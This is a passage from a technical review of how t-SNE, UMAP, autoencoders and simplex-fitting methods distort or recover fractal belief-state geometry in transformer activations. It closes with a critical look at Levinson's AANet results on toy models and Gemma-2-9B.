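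We can estimate the effect on ratios along a line by assuming that the method spreads contexts perfectly evenly. Each extra 0 required at the end of a context leaves a third as many contexts, which would fill a third of the area and so $1/\sqrt3$, or 58 per cent, of the width. With each extra 0, the drawn distance from the corner would therefore shrink to 58 per cent while the true distance shrinks to 34 per cent, so the drawn distance would be roughly the square root of the true one. A belief halfway between the corner and some other point would appear about 70 per cent of the way out. At the founding experiment's settings ($x=0.05$, $\alpha=0.85$), where each repeated token shrinks differences to about 9 per cent, the same belief would appear about 85 per cent of the way out.

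Diffusion maps have the opposite fault, at least on a filled triangle, where they compress the detail near the corners.

The embedding loses the fractal's scaling in the same way. Points spread evenly over part of a plane have dimension 2, whereas the beliefs in the worked example have a dimension of about 1.4 or 1.5. Real embeddings are not perfectly even, so these figures indicate the direction of the error and a plausible size. The error arises because McInnes and colleagues deliberately give each point its own distance scale to make the data look uniformly distributed.

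### Why small gaps become wide ones

At $\alpha=0.79$ and $x=0.11$, the three main pieces of the belief set are at least 0.14 apart. In a well-spread sample of several thousand contexts, a point's 15 nearest neighbours are much closer than that, so UMAP's graph has no links across the gap. With no attraction between the pieces, the random repulsion pushes them apart. The graph would be the same whether the gap were 0.14 or 1.4, so the width of the white space in the plot does not measure the width of the gap.

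t-SNE never sets a probability exactly to zero, but the result is similar. Suppose it has drawn two equal clusters at a distance $D$ that is large compared with their own widths. The forces between them balance when the total $p_{ij}$ across the gap equals the total $q_{ij}$ across it. The second total falls roughly as $1/D^2$, so $D$ grows as one over the square root of the first. If the true distance increases from three bandwidths to four, the Gaussian weights fall by a factor of $e^{3.5}$, or 33, and the drawn distance grows almost sixfold. In practice the optimiser often stops before reaching this balance.

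Bergam and colleagues proved more generally that for any data set with clusters, there is another with the same t-SNE solutions but arbitrarily weak separation, as measured by the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters. They constructed such a counterpart to a data set of 2,638 blood cells. Its points were nearly equidistant, yet its t-SNE plot looked almost the same as the original. They also took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most about one per cent. Different changes produced strikingly different plots. UMAP was similarly unstable on these points.

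The copies need many dimensions, so the theorem doesn't imply that a clean, flat triangle could be mistaken for anything. The theorem matters more for untrained networks, whose activations spread over many directions. A t-SNE plot of the untrained control could show convincing clusters that reflect very small differences in distance.

Conversely, t-SNE can draw isolated points too close to the rest of the data. Each point's probabilities $p_{j|i}$ sum to one however far it is from the others, so it is always attracted to some of them. Bergam and colleagues proved that no t-SNE solution can place a point much farther from the remaining points than about 3.3 times their diameter. On a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other points, while PCA kept most of them separate. Similarly, a few activations that don't belong to the belief figure,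 such as those at unusual positions, could become indistinguishable from it in a t-SNE plot.

### How a continuous region tears

Both methods can also create a gap where the data have none. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied this by adding one new point to a finished embedding and keeping the rest fixed. They sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds and moved the new point steadily from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Its best position on the t-SNE plot stayed with one cluster, then jumped to the other between 47 and 48 per cent of the way.

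The shape of the Student-t curve explains the jump. A linked point at distance $r$ pulls with a force proportional to

$$\frac{r}{1+r^2},$$

which is greatest at $r=1$ and weakens beyond that. A point midway between two distant groups feels equal pulls, but if it moves slightly towards one group, that group pulls harder and the other more weakly. The midpoint is therefore unstable. With springs, whose pull grows with distance, it would be stable. Liu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for t-SNE: near the midpoint, the forces push a point away along the line between the groups and pull it in from the sides.

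This matters for the worked example, where each pair of main pieces meets at a single point. At perplexity 30, only the few dozen contexts nearest each meeting point have many neighbours in both pieces. If the pieces start to drift apart, those contexts become unstable and tend to join one piece or the other. At the founding experiment's settings, the pieces overlap along the edges of the figure, so more contexts hold them together, and an empty gap between them in the plot would be false.

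t-SNE can tear a sheet even without such a weak spot. Liu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 points from a Swiss roll at a perplexity of 150, and it split the sheet in two. Very small perplexities create many shallow local minima where points get stuck, so the plot breaks into small clusters at arbitrary places. This happened in the two-cloud example at a perplexity of 5.

### The starting positions

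The optimiser can settle in different local minima of either objective, so the final layout depends on where the points start. Kobak and Linderman (2021) tested this in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, using 7,000 points sampled from a circle with a tiny amount of noise. From random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangle with several tears. Both recovered the circle when t-SNE started from PCA coordinates and UMAP started from Laplacian eigenmaps, which are closely related to diffusion maps.

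They then repeated a published comparison on three single-cell data sets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells each. Distance preservation is the correlation between pairwise distances in the data and in the plot. Reproducibility is the correlation between a subsample's coordinates when embedded alone and its coordinates in the full embedding.

| Method and start | Distance preservation | Reproducibility |
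|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

The original comparison concluded that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE. Judging by these numbers, the advantage came from UMAP's starting positions. *ActUp* (2023) also found that neither method could unroll a Swiss roll of 10,000 points without the eigenmap start. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: UMAP's optimisation makes local adjustments to the starting layout, so it mostly keeps whatever global structure is already there and can't create it from a random start.

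The better informed start depends on the data. In the examples of *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), which had strongly curved or interlocking shapes, UMAP kept the global structure when it started from a spectral embedding and lost it when it started from PCA. For a flat belief triangle, PCA is the natural choice if its first two components span the belief plane, because its picture is then already an affine copy of the triangle. A spectral start would begin from a distorted triangle and could inherit the repeated-direction problem of diffusion maps. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (2019) shows this problem on a long flat strip. UMAP produced knots or disconnected pieces when it started from the first diffusion coordinates, and a clean strip when it started from coordinates chosen to be independent. Running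 the optimiser for longer could also remove the knots.

If UMAP is initialised with PCA and produces a good triangle, the triangle may be left over from PCA. Researchers should therefore show the initial layout next to the final one, with an affine score for each.

### Larger neighbourhoods and weaker attraction

With a perplexity of 30, each point's t-SNE neighbourhood covers about 0.03 per cent of the data if the map includes all 88,572 prefixes from a network with a ten-token context. With 5,000 well-spread contexts, it covers 0.6 per cent. Thinning the data therefore widens each neighbourhood and saves memory.

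Papers disagree about how much a larger perplexity helps. *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) argues that t-SNE optimises local and global structure together and that a large enough perplexity brings out the global part. On a data set of known structure, the complete shape began to appear once the perplexity exceeded 30 per cent of the number of points, which would be 1,500 for a sample of 5,000. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) argues that no obvious parameter moves t-SNE or UMAP smoothly from local to global structure. The torn Swiss roll is consistent with both views, since its perplexity was only 15 per cent of the number of points.

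For a belief triangle, larger neighbourhoods should reduce both false clusters and differences in magnification. They turn Isomap into PCA, but they don't do the same to t-SNE, because t-SNE still makes each point's probabilities sum to one, even at a corner where most other points are far away. This gives corner points more attraction than their distances warrant and draws them inwards.

A second setting, exaggeration, multiplies all the attractive forces in t-SNE by a constant. Implementations normally use it only at the start, to help clusters form. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) analysed this phase in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* and derived rules for the constant and the step size. These rules also improved the embedding of a Swiss roll. Keeping the exaggeration on throughout gives denser clusters with more white space between them. Kobak and Linderman note that such plots look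 very similar to UMAP's. For a connected fractal, t-SNE without lasting exaggeration is therefore safer than UMAP.

Some variants are designed to preserve density. DensMAP, which *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021) covers, adds a term to UMAP's objective that rewards a correlation between the logarithms of each point's local radius in the data and in the plot. This makes dense regions look denser. But the correlation would also be perfect if every radius in the plot were the square root of the radius in the data, and a radius that shrinks to 34 per cent of its length with each token would then appear to shrink to 58 per cent. DensMAP can therefore show which regions are dense without preserving the fractal's ratios.

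### What these plots are good for

Criticism of t-SNE and UMAP has been fierce in single-cell biology, where one paper called their embeddings specious. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argue in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this criticism relied on inadequate measures. They concede that the plots don't preserve distances, but find, using measures of neighbourhoods and classes, that the plots contain useful biological information.

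The same defence applies to belief states, within limits. A plot can show that contexts fall into three groups, that each group has three parts, and which parts are neighbours. It can also separate two copies of a triangle that differ in some other variable, whereas a plot of two principal components may overlay them. Neighbourhoods are enough to identify these outer levels of the hierarchy, but recovering the simplex also requires ratios of distances.

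Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) made the most instructive use of UMAP on a transformer in *Embryology of a Language Model*, where they embedded susceptibilities rather than activations. A susceptibility measures how the loss on a token and the overall loss vary together when an attention head's weights are perturbed. They measured 16 susceptibilities for each of 260,000 tokens in context, one for each head in a two-layer language model. They then standardised the 16 columns and applied UMAP with 45 neighbours.

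The first principal component accounted for 95.2 per cent of the variance and the second for 2.6 per cent. UMAP showed a long body that followed these two directions, with a protrusion that Wang and colleagues named the spacing fin. The fin consists of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, that follow other spacing tokens, and those further out generally follow longer runs. The fin was invisible in a plot of the first three principal components because its tokens lay in a dense cluster with others. A streak of numerical tokens appeared only in the fifth component.

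This is good evidence that UMAP can reveal structure in low-variance directions, but weaker evidence that UMAP is necessary, because the comparison stopped at three components and the missing structure was in later ones. The fin's size and outline also could not be checked, because the true shape was not known. Wang and colleagues caution that UMAP distorts global distances and makes data look evenly dense.

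To guard against false clusters, they repeated the analysis with neighbour counts from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that didn't appear in every plot. They also measured, without UMAP, how average susceptibilities changed as the number of preceding spaces increased. Three other training runs of the model also produced a fin, though in two of them it never separated from the main body during training as it did in the first run.

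Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) applied PCA and UMAP to activations from GPT-2 and LLaMa in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. They found that activations at the first position were so large that they could obscure the structure among the others, which is another reason to leave that position out. They preferred UMAP to t-SNE because they expected it to keep global relationships better, but Kobak and Linderman attribute that advantage to initialisation. Neither model has known belief states, so the plots can't show how faithfully PCA or UMAP would recover them.

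### Checks that expose a tear

Changing only the random seed is a weak test when every run starts from the same PCA coordinates, because the same false gap can appear each time. The high reproducibility in Kobak and Linderman's table shows that runs agree, but they could all contain the same error. A stronger test also varies the start and the data, using a spectral start, PCA coordinates with added noise, and different subsamples. A gap that moves across the figure between runs is false, while one that stays in place still needs further checks.

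One check is to vary the neighbourhood size, which perplexity sets in t-SNE. For 5,000 contexts, perplexities of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 1,500 cover the range. Small clusters that vanish as the perplexity rises probably came from too small a neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues formalise this check with a singularity score, which measures how sensitive each point's position is to a tiny change in its input. The average of the highest scores falls quickly as perplexity increases and then levels off, and they recommend a perplexity near where the levelling begins. Computing the scores for 5,000 image features took them 16 seconds on a laptop. The singularity score finds fragments but can miss a single large tear, so they also use a perturbation score, which measures how far a point's drawn position jumps when its input moves a moderate distance. On the torn Swiss roll, the high perturbation scores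 lay exactly along the split.

If the belief plane is among the first few PCA components, colouring each point in the t-SNE or UMAP plot by its position in that plane helps distinguish real gaps from tears. The colour changes abruptly across a real gap but matches on the two edges of a tear. The reverse plot is just as useful. When points in the PCA plot are coloured by their t-SNE or UMAP position, a tear appears as a sharp colour boundary through a continuous region. Both plots assume that PCA has not hidden the gap, so they should include at least a third component.

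Dividing the embedding length of each link in the neighbour graph by its length in the activations gives a numerical version of the same check. A band of links with unusually high ratios marks a tear, while a real gap has few or no links across it. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software for inspecting such distortions.

One control is to embed an evenly filled triangle, using the same number of points and the same method settings as for the real sample. The triangle should have the same affine map into 64 dimensions and the same noise as the control clouds described earlier. Because it has no holes or gaps, any that appear come from the method, and gaps of about the same width in the real plot need no other explanation. If the filled triangle stays whole but the exact Mess3 beliefs break into pieces that should touch, the method can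 handle the noise and the flat shape but not the fractal's narrow bridges or uneven density.

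## Autoencoders and simplex fitting

An autoencoder reduces each activation to a few numbers, called the code, and learns to rebuild the activation from them. If all its layers are linear, it finds the same plane as PCA. Nonlinear layers let it follow a curved surface, but training then no longer keeps the code an affine copy of the beliefs. Simplex fitting restores part of that constraint by describing every activation as a mixture of a few corners. Only two of the studies below took measurements on transformers trained on HMMs, and both used sparse autoencoders. The other results come from derivations or other data.

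### A linear autoencoder finds PCA's plane

Suppose the activations $a_i$ have mean zero. A linear autoencoder with $k$ code units multiplies each activation by an encoder matrix $B$ and the resulting code by a decoder matrix $A$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - A B\, a_i \rVert^2 .$$

For a fixed decoder, the best reconstruction of $a_i$ is its perpendicular projection onto the space that the columns of $A$ span. The remaining error is the variance outside that space, which is smallest when the columns span the top $k$ principal directions. If $U$ is the matrix with those directions as columns, the solutions are

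$$A = UC, \qquad B = C^{-1}U^\top ,$$

where $C$ can be any invertible $k \times k$ matrix, because it cancels in the product $AB$. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved this and also showed that the error has no local minima other than these solutions.

The code is therefore $C^{-1}$ times the PCA coordinates. Its affine score equals PCA's, and it fails in the same cases.

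Baldi and Hornik expected gradient training to produce a fairly random $C$, so the first code unit need not match the first component. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) that a penalty on squared weights makes the principal directions recoverable from the decoder. The penalty makes the axes easier to interpret but doesn't affect whether the triangle is present.

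Training can still miss the PCA solution if the decoder is forced to be the transpose of the encoder. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that such a network can get stuck when the data have no variance in some directions and the initial weights are large. One code unit is enough to see why. Let its weight vector $w$ point in a direction without variance, so that every reconstruction is zero. Adding a small step $\delta$ towards the data changes the squared error for activation $a$ by approximately

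$$\bigl(\lVert w\rVert^2 - 2\bigr)(\delta\cdot a)^2 .$$

If $\lVert w\rVert^2$ exceeds 2, every small step towards the data increases the error. Activations from belief networks can have directions with almost no variance, so this could happen in practice. Small initial weights avoid the problem, and comparing the final error with PCA's shows whether it has occurred.

### What a nonlinear decoder can undo

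A nonlinear autoencoder replaces the two matrices with an encoder function $f$ and a decoder function $g$. For any invertible function $h$, the encoder $h\circ f$ and the decoder $g\circ h^{-1}$ reconstruct every activation exactly as before:

$$g\bigl(h^{-1}(h(f(a)))\bigr) = g(f(a)) .$$

Low reconstruction error therefore does not imply an affine code. One example of such a warping is

$$h(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\; z_2 + z_1^2),$$

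which the decoder can undo by subtracting $z_1^2$. Take an evenly filled equilateral triangle with a horizontal base and its third corner at the top, scaled so that each coordinate has variance 1. The warping bends the base into a U and lowers the affine score from 1 to 0.57, while the reconstruction error stays at zero.

*Properties from Mechanisms* (2021) proves that a standard autoencoder determines the true coordinates only up to an arbitrary invertible function. Knowing how the coordinates change from one observation to the next narrows the choice to functions compatible with that change. Belief states could provide such a constraint, because each token updates them through multiplication by that token's fixed matrix, followed by rescaling. Specifying the matrices would require already knowing the HMM, but training could learn them if the model were restricted to updates of this form.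 No published study appears to have tried this on transformer activations.

The architecture and the optimiser also influence which warping a network learns, but measurements on other data show that distortions do occur. In *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023), an ordinary autoencoder trained on a data set of the Earth greatly enlarged the Americas. Its reconstruction loss was half that of a version designed to limit distortion, so choosing between the two by reconstruction loss would have selected the more distorted map.

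The simplest way to prevent warping is to restrict the decoder. With a linear decoder, the best reconstruction is a perpendicular projection onto a plane, so even a very flexible encoder can't reconstruct the activations better than PCA. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) shows more generally that if the true decoder is a polynomial and the learned one is a polynomial of the same degree, perfect reconstruction implies that the code is correct up to an affine map. A quadratic decoder could therefore follow a gently curved belief surface without allowing arbitrary warping, provided the true surface is quadratic.

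Nonlinear autoencoders can also find structure that PCA misses. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) shows this for a hidden direction that the covariance matrix does not reveal. But in the same model, test loss is a poor guide to how well the autoencoder has learned the structure.

### Why fine detail hardly affects training

PCA applies one linear map everywhere, whereas a nonlinear autoencoder has to learn its map region by region. Missing small details adds little to its squared error, so training does little to make it learn them.

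In the worked example ($x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.6$), the beliefs have a total variance of 0.138, and detail below the third level of the fractal contributes only about 0.0015 of it. In the noisy control cloud described earlier, the noise in the 62 directions outside the belief plane has a variance of about 0.012. A two-unit autoencoder that follows the belief plane cannot reproduce this noise, so the noise remains as error. Losing the finer detail as well would raise the total loss by only about an eighth, and by even less in a network that also stores other variables.

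A training curve that has levelled off therefore doesn't show that the code contains the fractal. If the true beliefs are known, the errors $E_1, E_2, \dots$ at separate levels show whether it does. If they aren't, it helps to compare the code with PCA on the same contexts. Detail that appears in PCA's picture but not in the code suggests that the autoencoder has smoothed it away.

### What an isometry penalty adds

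Many newer autoencoders add a term to the loss that penalises distortion. The most relevant kind for a flat belief surface asks the decoder to preserve distances up to one overall scale. If $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at a point, the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ of $J^\top J$ are the squared factors by which it stretches small steps in different directions. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) describes a penalty of the form

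$$\int \sum_{i=1}^m\left(1-\frac{\lambda_i(z)}{\bar\lambda}\right)^2 d\nu(z),$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of these eigenvalues over all directions and points. The penalty is zero only if the decoder stretches every small step equally.

On a connected flat surface, a decoder that satisfies this condition and reconstructs the activations exactly can only rotate, reflect, shift and rescale the code, so the code is an affine copy of the belief triangle. In a test on a square sheet with a square hole, which resembles the problem of Mess3's central hole, the penalised autoencoder preserved the shapes of the sheet and the hole, while an ordinary one distorted them.

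The penalty acts on small steps, so it avoids Isomap's detours around holes, but it barely constrains how separate pieces fit together. At $\alpha=0.79$ and $x=0.11$, where real gaps divide the belief set, a local penalty applied only at data points would let each piece shift or rotate independently. Penalties that compare distances between distant points, as in *Multi-Scale Geometric Autoencoder* (2025), can fix this, but if those distances are path lengths through a neighbour graph, the detours return.

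Like Isomap, an isometry penalty cannot flatten a hemisphere without distortion. *Multi-Scale Geometric Autoencoder* therefore also offers a weaker penalty that preserves the shapes of small regions but lets their sizes change. This is too weak for belief states, because the map can still bend straight lines and change the ratios of distances along them.

The penalty in *Geometric Autoencoders* is weaker than its name suggests. It controls how the decoder changes areas, so on a flat surface it would not detect the warping $(z_1, z_2+z_1^2)$, which leaves every area unchanged. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) also surveys methods that train the code to match an existing embedding, such as a diffusion map. These methods can embed new activations quickly, but when they match a diffusion map, they copy its curved sides along with its useful features.

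Another option is to leave the code unconstrained and measure distances differently. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) describes decoding a path in the code and measuring its length among the activations. Warping the code doesn't change these lengths. However, they describe the surface without providing coordinates, so drawing the triangle requires a further step.

### Archetypal analysis

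Simplex fitting starts from the expected answer, a set of mixtures of a few pure types. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, introduced a method that finds the pure types, or archetypes, from the data. For $K$ archetypes $v_1,\dots,v_K$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \Bigl\lVert a_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}v_k \Bigr\rVert^2,
\qquad v_k = \sum_j c_{kj}a_j .$$

The weights $w_{ik}$ and $c_{kj}$ are non-negative, with $\sum_k w_{ik} = 1$ for each $i$ and $\sum_j c_{kj} = 1$ for each $k$. Each archetype is therefore a mixture of activations, and a mixture of archetypes approximates each activation. The weights $w_{ik}$ are the barycentric coordinates of activation $i$ in the fitted simplex.

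Cutler and Breiman developed the method to choose a few typical days for a computationally demanding simulation of air pollution. They proved that when $K$ is greater than one but smaller than the number of data points on the edge of the cloud, there is an optimal set of archetypes on that edge. This is because moving an inner archetype outwards produces a simplex that contains the old one, so the fit cannot get worse. But the archetypes' positions depend strongly on outliers, and adding a fourth archetype can move the first three.

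Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, proved that the solution is generally unique up to the order of the archetypes. The fitting algorithm may still stop at a local minimum, so they proposed starting from points with a large total distance from one another. When activations represent beliefs, this tends to select corners of the shape the activations form, which is a good start unless the most distant activation is an error.

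### The fitted corners and the true probabilities

If a network stores the worked example's beliefs on a flat surface, three archetypes at the corners of the 8/11 triangle derived earlier can fit all the activations almost perfectly. Each true belief is then related to its fitted weight by

$$b_k = \tfrac{1}{11} + \tfrac{8}{11}\,w_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{11b_k - 1}{8}.$$

After a single token 0, the true belief is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, but the fitted weights are $(0.7, 0.15, 0.15)$. At the outer corner, the observer is 82 per cent certain of the state, but the fitted weight is 100 per cent. The affine score is still 1 because the weights are an exact affine function of the true beliefs, even though they are not the probabilities of the original HMM's states.

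The weights are the probabilities of the rival HMM's states, so reading them as Mess3 beliefs gives wrong predictions. At an outer corner, where one weight is 1, the original matrices would give a 48 per cent chance of seeing the same token again, but the ideal prediction is 44 per cent. At the founding experiment's settings, the fitted triangle and the simplex almost coincide, so the difference hardly matters.

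Minimum-volume fitting looks for the smallest simplex that encloses the data. Unlike archetypal analysis, it can place corners outside the data. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) traces the idea to Craig and reviews the proofs that it recovers the true simplex when the data are "sufficiently scattered". For three states, the main part of this condition is that the smallest convex region around the beliefs must contain the largest circle that fits inside the true triangle. Beliefs must therefore reach every edge of the triangle, but they need not reach its corners.

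Mess3 fails this condition because its beliefs never touch an edge. In the worked example, the smallest enclosing triangle is the 8/11 triangle, so minimum-volume fitting gives the same answer as archetypal analysis. The same limitation applies to any HMM whose token matrices have only positive entries, because no token can rule out a state. Minimum-volume fitting has an advantage over archetypal analysis only when tokens can rule out states but the beliefs do not reach all the corners.

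Noise is also a problem because the enclosing simplex depends only on the outermost points. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) proves that the method can tolerate noise, but only under a stronger scattering condition, which Mess3 also fails. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Via Archetypal Analysis* lets archetypes lie outside the data but penalises their distance from it. The penalty's strength partly determines the size of the simplex, so the fitted size is not evidence about the HMM.

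### AANet: a simplex inside an autoencoder

Archetypal analysis needs a flat simplex, since it rebuilds each activation as a linear mixture. van Dijk, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks*, removed this requirement by putting the simplex in the code of a nonlinear autoencoder. Their Archetypal Analysis network, AANet, works as follows for $K$ corners:

1. The encoder outputs $K-1$ numbers, $z_1,\dots,z_{K-1}$.
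2. The last weight is whatever remains, $z_K = 1-\sum_{k<K}|z_k|$.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from all $K$ weights.
4. To find a corner in activation space, one sets its weight to 1 and the others to 0, then runs the decoder.

The loss has three terms. One way to write it is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a-g(z)\rVert^2
+\lambda_1\max\Bigl(0,\sum_{k<K}|z_k|-1\Bigr)
+\lambda_2\sum_{k<K}\max(0,-z_k).$$

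The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises weights that add up to more than one, and the third penalises negative weights. Both constraints are soft, so a few points can fall slightly outside the simplex.

These terms do not determine how much of the simplex the data fill. To pull the corners close to the data, van Dijk and colleagues add random noise to the code during training. The decoder can then reliably distinguish two activations only if their codes are far apart, which encourages the encoder to spread the data across the whole simplex. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 left about 0.1 per cent of points outside the simplex. More noise moves the corners inside the data, and less can leave them far outside.

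For belief states, the noise setting therefore affects how closely the weights resemble probabilities. It also limits how much detail AANet can recover. A noise standard deviation of 0.05 is larger than the network's precision of about 0.02, so AANet may blur parts of the fractal that the activations contain.

In their main geometric test, van Dijk and colleagues placed 2,000 points on a triangle and projected them onto spheres of decreasing radius. AANet and five other archetypal methods all found the corners when the surface was nearly flat, but only AANet found them on the most strongly curved surfaces. This is good evidence that AANet can find corners on a curved surface, though the points filled the triangle evenly, without the gaps or crowded corners of Mess3.

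Even a perfect outline leaves the interior undetermined. Consider the map

$$b_k \mapsto \frac{b_k^2}{b_1^2+b_2^2+b_3^2}.$$

Squaring each belief weight and renormalizing keeps the triangle's corners and edges in place, and a decoder can undo it, but it moves $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to about $(0.66, 0.24, 0.11)$. The resulting weights are non-negative and sum to one, but they are too concentrated on the most likely state and are no longer an affine function of the original weights. Excluding this kind of error would require an isometry penalty.

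The number of corners is also uncertain. Van Dijk and colleagues choose it by running AANet with increasing $K$ and taking the value at which the loss stops falling steeply, called the elbow. This worked on artificial simplices with two to five corners. But an AANet with three corners has two free coordinates, and a nonlinear decoder can turn a triangle into a disc or a square. An elbow at three therefore shows that two coordinates are enough, but doesn't by itself show that the data form a triangle.

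### Levinson's test on known beliefs

Levinson combined AANet with sparse autoencoders, in which each unit has its own direction in activation space. Levinson added this stage partly because of the entanglement seen in the PCA plots.

The test network, the one behind those plots, had three layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream, a context of 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 432 combined tokens. It predicted the next token correctly 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing. Levinson then applied the following pipeline:

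1. Train sparse autoencoders with 256 units on each layer, allowing between 3 and 25 active units per activation.
2. Cluster the units so that the directions in each group lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace.
3. For each cluster, rebuild the part of the activation that its units contribute.
4. Fit AANets with two to five corners to that part and look for the elbow.

For the clusters associated with Mess3, the elbow fell at three corners. The best setting used layer 1, 12 active units and six clusters. Each process matched a different cluster, and the sixth cluster appeared to be noise.

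The scores in the next table come from linear regressions that predict the true beliefs from the activity of each cluster, tested on held-out data. They measure how much belief information the sparse autoencoder and the clustering preserved. Because they are not affine scores of AANet's coordinates, they don't show how accurately AANet recovered each triangle.

For comparison, the last column gives the score for predicting each process's belief from that process's latest output alone, which the paper does not report. In Mess3, this output accounts for a belief variance of $\tfrac32(\alpha-\tfrac13)^2$. The total variance is at most 2/3, its value for an observer who is always certain, which gives a lower bound for the score. For the first process, the total calculated earlier gives a direct estimate of the score. The table assumes that Levinson's labels follow the order of the parameters.

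| Process | $x$, $\alpha$ | Cluster score, $R^2$ | Latest output alone, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Mess3 | 0.05, 0.85 | 0.893 | about 0.80 |
| Second Mess3 | 0.075, 0.90 | 0.719 | at least 0.72 |
| Third Mess3 | 0.10, 0.95 | 0.314 | at least 0.85 |
| First Bloch Walk | – | 0.551 | not calculated |
| Second Bloch Walk | – | 0.577 | not calculated |

Only the first Mess3 cluster clearly contains information beyond the latest output. The second does no better than the bound, and the third is far below it whichever parameters it has. Levinson fairly calls the recovery partial, but these results show no evidence of structure finer than the three main pieces in two of the three triangles.

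Levinson also chose the best setting knowing the true beliefs, selecting it from a sweep over layers, sparsity levels and numbers of clusters, and used those beliefs to match clusters to processes. Using held-out data guards against overfitting in the regressions, but it does not correct for picking the best of many runs. An appendix lists three active units, not 12, as best for the Mess3 component. Someone without the true beliefs would not know which of these settings to trust.

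In the other test on HMM-trained transformers, a sparse autoencoder did not improve the recovered transitions. X repeated the clustering of activations into four states, described earlier, after passing them through a sparse autoencoder with 128 units. The error in the transitions was almost unchanged in the easy setting (0.117, against 0.114 for the raw activations) but higher in the medium setting (0.258 against 0.221) and the hard one (0.416 against 0.360). X tested only one configuration, trained for two passes over the data, so others might do better. Still, the result shows that a sparse autoencoder can lose information that a simple method would have found in the raw activations.

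### Candidate simplices in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson then applied the pipeline to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using an existing sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units. Levinson clustered the units into 512 and then 768 groups and fitted AANets with two to seven corners, which produced 13 candidates. Eleven had an elbow at three corners and two had one at four.

The true beliefs of such a model are unknown, and sparse autoencoders can produce a misleading simplex. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that individual autoencoder units often cover different regions of one continuous surface. Several such units can span a triangle even if the model never uses mixtures of its corners. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact.

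To test whether the model uses genuine mixtures, Levinson took the 50 next tokens whose predicted probabilities varied most. For each token, he fitted one regression predicting its log-probability from the AANet coordinates and a separate regression for each of the cluster's units. If the model uses genuine mixtures, the coordinates should predict better than the best single unit. The test used two sets of contexts, one near the corners of the simplex and one in the interior.

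| Cluster | Units | Tokens better predicted near corners | Tokens better predicted in the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |

These five of the 13 candidates passed in at least one set. None of the three null clusters passed in either set. A caption mentions one that passed in the interior, but the table's figures contradict it. The clearest case was cluster 512_181, where the average $R^2$ near the corners was 0.612 for the coordinates and 0.539 for the best unit.

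Levinson treats the difference between five and zero as the central result, but three null clusters are too few to support a strong conclusion. If real and null clusters were equally likely to pass and five of the 16 passed, all three null clusters would still fail about 29 per cent of the time. The very small p-values for individual clusters do not strengthen this comparison. They are also calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, although the predictions come from the same contexts.

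The comparison also favours the coordinates because three barycentric coordinates contain two independent numbers, while a single unit provides only one. Any cluster with two useful dimensions could pass, even if it doesn't store a probability distribution. A fairer test of the simplex would compare the coordinates with the best pair of units, or with the cluster's first two principal components.

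Levinson also tried to change the model's output by pushing activations towards a corner. A second language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. Cluster 768_596, whose corners seem to correspond to third-, first- and second-person text, had the highest score, 0.419. Null clusters scored from 0.150 to 0.358, overlapping with most of the real clusters' scores. Even in the best cluster, the judge rarely recognised text from the second-person corner, although most of the near-corner examples lay there. The evidence is therefore better for a meaningful direction between first and third person than for a triangle.

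Levinson concludes that a proper test needs realistic text with known positions in a simplex. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* has since provided something close to this. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden eight-state variable shifted its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The transition probabilities and the model's token probabilities are known, so an ideal observer's belief can be calculated at every position.

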